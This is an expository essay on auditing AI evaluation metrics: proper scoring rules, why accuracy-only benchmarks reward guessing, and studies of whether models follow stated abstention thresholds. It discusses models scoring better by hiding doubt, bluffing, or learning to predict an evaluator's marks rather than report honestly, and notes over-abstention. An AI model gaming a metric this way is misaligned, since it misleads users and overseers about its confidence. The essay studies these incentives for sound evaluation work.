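# Auditing AI evaluation metrics for incentives to misreport

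## What it means for a metric to reward honest reports

An evaluation metric is a rule that assigns a number to an AI system's output. Examples include accuracy on exam questions, the average error of a model's stated probabilities, the share of users who prefer its reply to another model's, and the grade a second model gives its summary of an article. Researchers usually judge a metric by how closely it tracks the quality they care about. That check does not show whether a model could score better by reporting something other than what it believes.

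Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems pushed weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyze the weather. He doubted that any scheme could avoid this in general, but thought it seemed possible when forecasts were stated as probabilities. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, raise the same worry about metrics for machine-written text. They call a metric statistically aligned if it correlates with human ratings, and strategically aligned if it resists changes to a text that add no relevant information. A correlation measured on ordinary text gives little information about how well the metric scores text that a person or training process has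 shaped to raise the score.

### Metrics as payment rules

A metric can be treated as a rule that rewards reports with scores. The *report* is whatever the metric scores, which may be an answer, an abstention such as "I don't know", a stated probability or a text. The *honest report* states what the model believes, including how sure it is, and a *misreport* is any other report. A *best response* is a report with the highest expected score given the model's beliefs. A metric rewards honest reports if the honest report is a best response whatever the model believes. If a misreport has a higher expected score than the honest report, the difference measures the incentive to misreport.

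Scores can shape a language model by several routes. Training is the most direct, because if developers train on the score, each update makes higher-scoring behavior more common. A score can also act through selection. Suppose two versions of a model know the same things, but one rounds its confidence up. If the metric rewards rounding up, a team that keeps the better-scoring version keeps the rounding. Scores can also influence a developer's decisions about training data, prompts and what to publish. As one sign of how much attention particular benchmarks get, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which listed results on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and mathematics. "A model optimizing the metric" covers all of these routes, none of which requires the model or anyone else to intend a misreport.

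The best response therefore shows which reports a metric favors, but it is weaker evidence of how a trained model will behave. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Classical incentive theory assumes that an agent has fixed goals and is rewarded when it reports. Training changes the agent's goals, and developers then rely on its behavior in deployment, where honest answers earn no reward. The paper proves that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest model, even if every mark given during training is correct. A model that has learned to predict what the evaluator would mark as correct earns the same marks as an honest one, and the two differ only later, on cases the evaluator would get wrong. A well-designed metric removes one reason to misreport, but training can still produce a model that predicts the evaluator's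 marks instead of reporting honestly.

### Proper scoring rules

The theory is close to complete for stated probabilities. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if stating the probability one believes gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the general idea back to at least 1952.

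Take a yes/no question, such as whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, and a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. It must report some probability r. The Brier score is the squared difference between r and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. The model expects to pay (1 − r)² with probability 0.7 and r² with probability 0.3:

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is 2r − 1.4, which equals zero at r = 0.7. The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum, and the honest report is the unique best response. For any belief p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The model's report affects only the second term, so a misreport raises the expected penalty by exactly the square of its distance from the belief.

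Now drop the square and score the model by absolute error. The expected penalty becomes

0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r

Suppose a model believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and is graded by absolute error. If it reports r, its expected error is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which falls as r rises, so its best response is to report 1. Reporting 0.7 honestly gives an expected error of 0.42, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. For any belief p above one half, claiming certainty lowers the expected error by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks at 0.125 when p is 0.75. Absolute error therefore rewards a model for hiding its doubt, even though it looks like a reasonable way to grade probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery make the equivalent point about the linear score, which rewards the probability placed on what happened. They write that it is not proper, "despite its intuitive appeal".

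The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. For a model with a belief of 0.7 that reports r, the expected score is 0.7 ln r + 0.3 ln(1 − r), which also peaks at r = 0.7. The table compares how the three rules score a few possible reports from the same model.

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
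|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.210 | 0.420 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.340 | −0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 0.304 | −1.389 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | minus infinity |

The same report is best under both the Brier and log scores, but the two penalize overconfidence very differently. Raising a forecast from 0.99 to 1 barely changes the Brier penalty, but it makes the log penalty infinite if the event doesn't happen. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that optimizing the log score is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a probability distribution to data. Developers also pretrain language models this way to predict the next token. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that the literature uses both sign conventions, so it is worth checking whether a given author treats higher or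 lower scores as better.

A theorem explains why some scoring rules reward honest reports and others don't. John McCarthy stated a version of it in 1956, Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved it in a more general form. The theorem is easy to picture for a yes/no question when scores are signed so that higher is better. A fixed report, say 0.7, gets one score if the answer is yes and another if it is no, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the model's belief that the answer is yes. Every other possible report has its own line. At any given belief, the best report is the one whose line is highest.

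The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it may curve upward like a bowl but never downward. A rule is proper when each report's line touches that upper edge at the belief equal to the report. Conversely, scoring each report according to the line that touches a convex curve at that point always gives a proper rule. If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

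With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the Brier score corresponds to the curve −p(1 − p). The tangent at p = 0.7 runs from −0.49 at p = 0 to −0.09 at p = 1, which are the two scores a report of 0.7 can receive. Under absolute error, when the belief is 0.7, the line for a report of 0.7 is at −0.42 and the line for a report of 1 is at −0.30, so reporting 1 gives a better expected score than reporting honestly.

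There are thus as many proper rules as convex curves, and propriety alone does not determine which to use. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Some proper rules are also not useful for eliciting confidence. The zero-one score, which gives a point whenever the outcome rated most likely occurs, is proper but not strictly proper, because our model's expected score is 0.7 whether it reports 0.7, 0.51 or 1. Further processing of the scores can also make a proper rule improper. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the resulting "skill score" is generally improper even when the original score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

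### Calibration is a different property

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the cases they give probability p, a share p turn out true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, whereas a scoring rule can grade a single forecast.

Calibration is desirable, but a calibrated forecaster can still tell us very little. Brier's paper includes a small example of ten forecasts, where it rained on three of the occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. Brier's own version of the score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures used above. On that scale, the constant forecast scores 0.42, and the actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions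 from dry ones, scored 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A proper score does not fully replace a calibration measure, because it mixes the forecaster's errors with the unpredictability of the world. Someone who gives a fair coin a probability of one half has made no mistake, yet receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 on every toss. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) states this formally. Proper scoring rules reward truthful forecasts, but they are not *complete*, because the average penalty for correct forecasts does not vanish as the sample grows. A measure that always equals zero never rewards a misreport either, though it is worthless. Calibration measures try to isolate the forecaster's own error, but a measure that does this may no longer reward honesty, so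 that has to be checked separately.

### What a language model believes

So far we have assumed a belief of 0.7. With a real model, someone has to specify what the belief is and what counts as reporting it honestly.

An honest report can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are accurate 99% of the time. When the linesmen err and the referee repeats their call, his report is honest but wrong. Even when the speaker's belief is fixed, a question such as "What is the value of V?" can honestly be read as asking for a best guess, a probability, an expected value, or only a claim the speaker holds to be true. Friedl and colleagues choose the best guess. That is too lenient for auditing metrics, because a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure would give the same honest answer, and many problems with metrics concern that difference.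 The stricter standard used here requires an honest report to include how sure the model is. Some formats don't allow this, such as multiple choice, where the model can give only a letter and not a probability such as 0.7.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets out the three ways researchers infer a model's confidence in practice: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, sampling many answers and counting how often they agree, and asking the model how confident it is.

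These methods can give very different results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared them on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, using models that got 16% to 29% of the questions right. The models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. One could conclude that the token probabilities are the real belief and the stated confidence is a misreport.

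The token probabilities are an unreliable standard, though. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, holding each model's answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The scores were mostly below the models' accuracy after the bare question and always above it after the original prompt. Rescaling cannot fix this, because the change of context also changed how the answers ranked by confidence. I would not treat any one of these scores as the model's belief.

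Models do seem to have an internal confidence that can be measured. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted the later abstentions. GPT-4o, for instance, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, measured from token probabilities calibrated on separate questions. The researchers also changed the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Shifting these from a low-confidence toward a high-confidence pattern cut abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The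 researchers conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state.

We can work out the best response to a metric without deciding how to measure a model's belief. The derivation takes a belief as given and finds the report with the best expected score, so if absolute error rewards exaggeration at every belief between one half and one, it does so however we measure the belief. The choice of measure matters when an experimenter claims that a particular model misreported, because the claim depends on that choice. Comparing scoring rules avoids part of this problem. If a model gives different probabilities for the same question when only the announced scoring changes, they cannot both match a single fixed belief. Even then, Kim and Kang's results suggest caution, because a change in the prompt's wording might shift the model's confidence by itself.

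### Six questions for any metric

An auditor can examine any metric by answering six questions, and absolute error shows how the first few work.

1. What does the model report? Here it is a probability between 0 and 1.
2. What would the honest report be? It is the probability the model believes, 0.7 in the example. For free text this is much harder to pin down.
3. Which report pays best? For any belief above one half, it is 1.
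4. How large is the gain? It is 0.12 in the example and never more than 0.125. Whether that is large depends on the gaps between the models being compared.
5. Do models actually take the gain? Algebra cannot settle this. It takes experiments that train on the metric, select by it, or tell a model how it will be scored.
6. What does a repair cost? Squaring the error costs almost nothing. A repair that needs probabilities from a system that only produces text, or many extra model calls, may cost more than the problem it solves.

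## Accuracy on factual questions

Most tests of what a language model knows report its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by guessing and usually might gain a point.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues) gives a short proof. It appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and is the published version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

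Suppose a question has a finite list of possible replies, some of them abstentions and the rest answers. The grader gives every abstention 0 and every answer either 0 or 1, and at least one answer gets a 1. The model assigns each answer a probability of being right, which is also that answer's expected score. Since at least one answer must be right, these probabilities add up to 1 or more, so at least one of them is positive. An abstention has an expected score of 0, so abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

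A guess scores higher on average than abstaining unless the model is certain that the guess is wrong, in which case the two tie. The size of the gain depends on the question format, as Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. On a four-option question, a random pick scores a quarter of a point on average. When the model has to write its own answer, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. The gain can be tiny. OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which succeeds one time in 365. But the gain is never negative, and it adds up over thousands of questions.

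Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and can only guess at random on the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it gets 10 more right and 30 wrong on average, for an expected score of 70. Guessing almost certainly raises its score, because the chance that all 40 guesses are wrong is about 1 in 100,000. A second model that can answer 65 questions and abstains on the rest would score 65, five points below the first model's expected score with guessing, even though it can answer more questions and gives no wrong answers.

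Like the zero-one score, accuracy favors the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, but a correct answer earns the same point whether that probability was 26% or 99%. Giving the model a search engine reduces the number of questions it is unsure about, but the model still has an incentive to guess on the rest.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They asked each question first on its own, then with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess if unsure.

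| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave 3.7 times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini. OpenAI's post had reported a similar pattern in the company's earlier testing, where o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy (24% against 22%) but got many more questions wrong (75% against 26%).

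With the added note, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was correct. Most of its abstentions without the note had been sensible, but they were enough to rank it below o4-mini on accuracy.

These figures show that accuracy can favor the model that guesses more, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show that accuracy scoring made o4-mini a guesser. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), whom Ravikumar cites, provide some evidence on training. They compared two pairs of models on 20 datasets, with one model in each pair given extra training for reasoning, and found that the reasoning versions were 24% worse at abstaining on average. Such training often rewards only correct final answers, which would produce this effect, though the training also changes much else about a model.

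### How common this kind of scoring is

Kalai and colleagues checked how many influential benchmarks reward guessing, drawing their sample from four leaderboards instead of picking benchmarks they already suspected. Two of the leaderboards combine existing tests. The Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a long-running evaluation project, has five, and the Open LLM Leaderboard has six. Three tests appear on both, so together they cover eight. The other two leaderboards each cover a single benchmark: SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from dozens of fields.

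Nine of the ten evaluations give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice tests with no such option, mathematics problems where a grader compares the final answer with a key, and SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or fails.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than bluffing. The instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a grader might well describe "I don't know" that way. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. AI graders also sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct, particularly when it is long, which further rewards bluffing.

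The review is small, and the researchers consulted the leaderboards in June 2025. The full HELM suite contains hundreds of tests, some of which give credit for expressing uncertainty. One test, for social bias, includes questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer, such as which of two people of different religions probably planted a bomb. The researchers argue that such tests rarely appear on the leaderboards people look at.

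A more recent leaderboard, from the company Artificial Analysis, looks only slightly different. It combines nine evaluations in its overall ranking of models, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the scoring rule for each. Only one, AA-Omniscience, has a listed score that treats an abstention differently from a wrong answer, and the part of it that does so carries 5% of the total weight.

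### What scoring does not explain

Accuracy scoring can help explain why false answers persist through a model's development, but not where they come from. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none. A model that generates only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't make that distinction for ones it has rarely or never seen. In a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

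The result applies to models whose probabilities still match their training data, and later training can teach a model to abstain instead of guessing. Changing the scoring would remove a reason for developers to keep the guesses, although pretraining would still produce them.

### Penalties the model doesn't know about

The obvious repair is to subtract points for errors. The *net score*, which Kalai and colleagues trace to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. A model that believes its answer has a probability p of being right expects

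p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from answering. This is positive only if p is above one half, so the threshold t is 50%. For a general penalty L, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), and the threshold is L/(1 + L). Plain accuracy is the case where L is zero, so its threshold is zero too.

In the earlier example, guessing blindly on 40 questions now lowers the score from 60 to 40. On SimpleQA, when given only the question, GPT-5-mini gets a net score of −4.8 and o4-mini gets −56.2, so GPT-5-mini ranks higher even though o4-mini is more accurate. A model that refused every question would score 0, higher than both.

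AA-Omniscience is the best-known benchmark built on this rule. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Another model sorts each reply into one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so partially correct answers earn nothing, just like abstentions. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best was Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, although its accuracy of 36% was below the 39% that GPT-5 and Grok 4 reached. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. None came close to doing so, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version might reduce the penalty to half a point, which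 would lower the threshold from one half to one third.

The scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy and describing the index as a net score. The test now has 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score implies that it is wrong on about 22% of the questions. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 therefore leads Carbon by about nine points on accuracy but trails it by eight on the net score.

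The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, defined as wrong answers divided by all replies that weren't fully correct. Used alone, this metric has the opposite flaw to accuracy, because a model can score a perfect 0% by never answering. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to have known most of the answers, so it probably declined almost every question it didn't get right.

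The company's overall ranking doesn't use the net score. It adds accuracy, with a weight of 10%, to one minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. This changes the threshold, and makes it depend on how the model does on the other questions. If c is the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, one more answer raises the total only if

p > 1 / (1 + 2(1 − c) − h)

The threshold is about 42% for a model with an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 20%, and about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For Fable 5.1, whose hallucination rate works out at roughly 69%, it is close to or above 100%, so even replacing an abstention with a correct answer would add almost nothing to the total and might lower it. This is because the benchmark divides a model's errors by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Each new correct answer reduces that number, which raises the hallucination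 rate. Combining two simple metrics with clear incentives can therefore produce a metric whose incentives are hard to see.

### What is the honest reply when the penalty is hidden?

A model needs the penalty for a wrong answer to work out how confident it should be before answering. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't give the size of the penalty. A model that is 60% confident therefore can't determine whether to answer, because answering gains 0.2 points on average if the penalty is 1 but loses 1 point on average if the penalty is 4.

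The model's best response then depends only on the average penalty it expects, because the expected score falls linearly as L rises. If a model considered plain accuracy and the net score equally likely, its expected penalty would be one half, and it should answer whenever it is more than one third sure. Two models with the same knowledge and equally good calibration could therefore get different scores because they assumed different penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the related point that when the threshold is unstated, no single model can be best in general unless it is always right.

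The fully honest reply in this situation would be something like "probably Carl Ginet, but I'm only 60% sure", since neither a bare answer nor an abstention conveys the 60%. AA-Omniscience requires the answer alone. Its grader instructions include a reply that admits ignorance and then names two candidates, one of them correct, and classify it as not attempted. A model that is more than 50% sure therefore scores better by leaving out its doubts. The net score corrects the incentive to guess when a correct answer is unlikely, but it still scores an answer the same way whether the model is 51% or 99% sure.

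One reason to hide the penalty anyway is that users rarely state one. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 80%, and didn't tell the systems, because they wanted to measure how the products behave as sold. Google's system had the highest accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's, but it almost never abstained, and OpenAI's scored higher once the penalty was applied.

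The test also included 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents. Google's system answered these 98% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. Do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer to these questions as an error, even a true one, because they wanted systems to rely on the documents. OpenAI's system would still lead Google's without this rule, but the rule accounts for most of the lead. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came third.

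Scoring with a hidden penalty for wrong answers can show how cautious a product is by default and whether that suits a particular use. It is a poor test of whether a model reports its beliefs honestly, because a model that answers when it is 60% confident may have assumed that the penalty for errors is small.

### When users want a guess

One objection is that people often want a best guess. Someone trying to remember the name of a film would rather hear a likely title than "I don't know", and can check it in seconds. A programmer with a good set of tests may prefer a patch that has a 30% chance of working to no patch. For these users a wrong answer does little harm, and accuracy measures roughly what they care about.

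The objection holds in those cases, and a guess isn't a misreport if the user has asked for one and understands what they are getting. But a model that abstains by default can still guess on request. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess, GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, was slightly more accurate (21.8% versus 20.2%). An evaluator who wants to measure best guesses can ask for them by adding one sentence to the prompt.

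Measuring accuracy without that sentence applies the film-lover's preferences to every user. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, which could hurt someone if it is too high. A user who asks about the elevator will rarely add that a wrong answer could do harm, and selecting a model for accuracy does not reward it for treating the two questions differently.

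## Penalties for wrong answers stated in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, including any penalty for wrong answers. They call this format an *open rubric*. For the net score, the added sentence would give the payoffs and instruct the model to abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. The note instructing GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess was an open rubric for plain accuracy.

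### Two ways to write the same rule

Under the penalty rule from the previous section, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses L points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p of being right is above t = L/(1 + L).

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues use a different wording, in which errors score 0 and abstentions score t. Answering has an expected score of p and abstaining always scores t, so answering is better when p is above t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this version into the penalty version. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention now scores 0, and an error scores −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. Neither step changes which reply has the highest expected score.

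The table applies both versions to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Penalty version: answering (abstaining earns 0) | Reward version: answering | Reward version: abstaining | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Abstain |

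Once the question states the rule, answering amounts to claiming that p is above t, and abstaining amounts to claiming that it is below. The honest reply therefore also earns the highest average score, whatever the model believes. In the reward version, the wrong choice lowers the average score by the distance between p and t. Our model would lose 0.1 points on average by abstaining at a threshold of 50%, and 0.15 by answering at 75%.

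An answer given under a single 75% threshold doesn't distinguish 76% confidence from 99%. Asking the same question at several thresholds narrows the range, since a model that answers at 75% and abstains at 90% implies a confidence between the two. Averaging the score over all thresholds gives a proper scoring rule for stated probabilities.

This argument assumes that the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A model that is wrongly 95% confident will answer under all four rules in the table and lose heavily at L = 9, even though its reports are honest.

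### Would developers adopt a technique that reduces errors?

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rule would make developers more likely to adopt a technique that reduces false answers. In this technique, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The test used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025.

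The researchers ran each model with and without this technique, first with the scoring rule hidden and then with the rule stated. Each cell below gives the average score without the technique, then with it. The net score is the score when L = 1.

| Model | Accuracy, rule hidden | Net score, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
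| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the error rate. When the rule was hidden, the technique cut errors from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a team that judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the technique raised every score.

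Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it, because the hidden net score also favored the technique for all four models. The gain of one or two points in accuracy with the rule stated comes from a second attempt, not from abstention. That rule tells the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues changed the technique for this case and had the model pick the better of its two answers.

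Stating the rule did change how the models replied. Without the technique, their net scores were 3 to 20 points higher when the question stated the rule. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also rose 9 points when it was told to guess, which suggests that it had been leaving many questions unanswered that it would have gotten right.

The models did much worse under harsher penalties. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the technique all four had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that the percentage of a model's attempted answers that were correct was below the threshold, which is 90% at L = 9.

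Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The scores alone are also consistent with a model that accurately estimates its chance of being right but doesn't apply the threshold when deciding whether to answer.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separates these possibilities. To follow a stated threshold, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four model families and three stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions, half from the trivia set TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

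With a stated threshold of 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, they abstained about as often at a threshold of 50%, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might therefore wrongly conclude that the checkpoints were carefully applying the 75% threshold. Even with no scoring rule, the extra line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

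Raising the threshold did little to increase abstention even when models had room to abstain more. The models already abstaining on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold had little room, but four others, with up to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line added. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, the 12 checkpoints also had plenty of room, and the higher threshold reduced their abstention by 5.5 points.

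Some of the decisions were also inconsistent with one another. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 50% but answers it at 90%, no fixed belief fits both decisions, because its belief should be below 50% in the first case and above 90% in the second. Without the extra line, Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. This test doesn't require measuring the model's belief, but it can't rule out that the stated threshold shifts the belief or that some reversals are noise.

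To check whether the models could apply a threshold, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly. Some checkpoints partly relied on their own estimates instead of the supplied probability, so this is not a pure test of applying the rule. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

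### Applying the threshold outside the model

Another option is not to let the model decide whether to answer. Moon collected each model's best guess, asked it in a new conversation whether the guess was correct, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible replies. Moon then recalibrated these confidence figures on questions with known answers and kept only the guesses with confidence above the threshold.

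As the threshold rises, this method can only answer the same number of questions or fewer. It answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, while models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. In the reward version of the score, the external threshold scored 0.067 points per question higher than the "I abstain" line at 50%, with no clear difference at 75% and an advantage of only 0.006 at 90%.

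Those results relied on known answers from the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated the confidence on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a 75% threshold, the method scored 0.071 points below the "I abstain" line and did worse than abstaining on everything. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the method cautious, though it still beat the line at 50%. An external threshold guarantees that coverage responds in the right direction, but to score well it also needs labeled questions similar to those the model will face.

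### Larger models and other wordings

Kumaran and colleagues found that larger models respond to a stated confidence threshold but don't apply it as instructed. In a further test on their 1,000 multiple-choice questions, they told four models to answer only if their confidence was above a given level, which varied from 0% to 100%. As the level rose, GPT-4o abstained more and the answers it gave became more accurate. But it was far too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, where it should always have answered.

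Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. It should have answered every question, because each had four options and a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The prompt's wording may have contributed to the abstentions, because it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice.

Wording mattered even more for Gemma 3 27B. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their results show that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it would with an arbitrarily chosen wording.

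Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. The prompt stated a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer but left the models to work out how confident they needed to be to answer, which is 99% at the highest penalty. Changing the penalty barely affected how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were.

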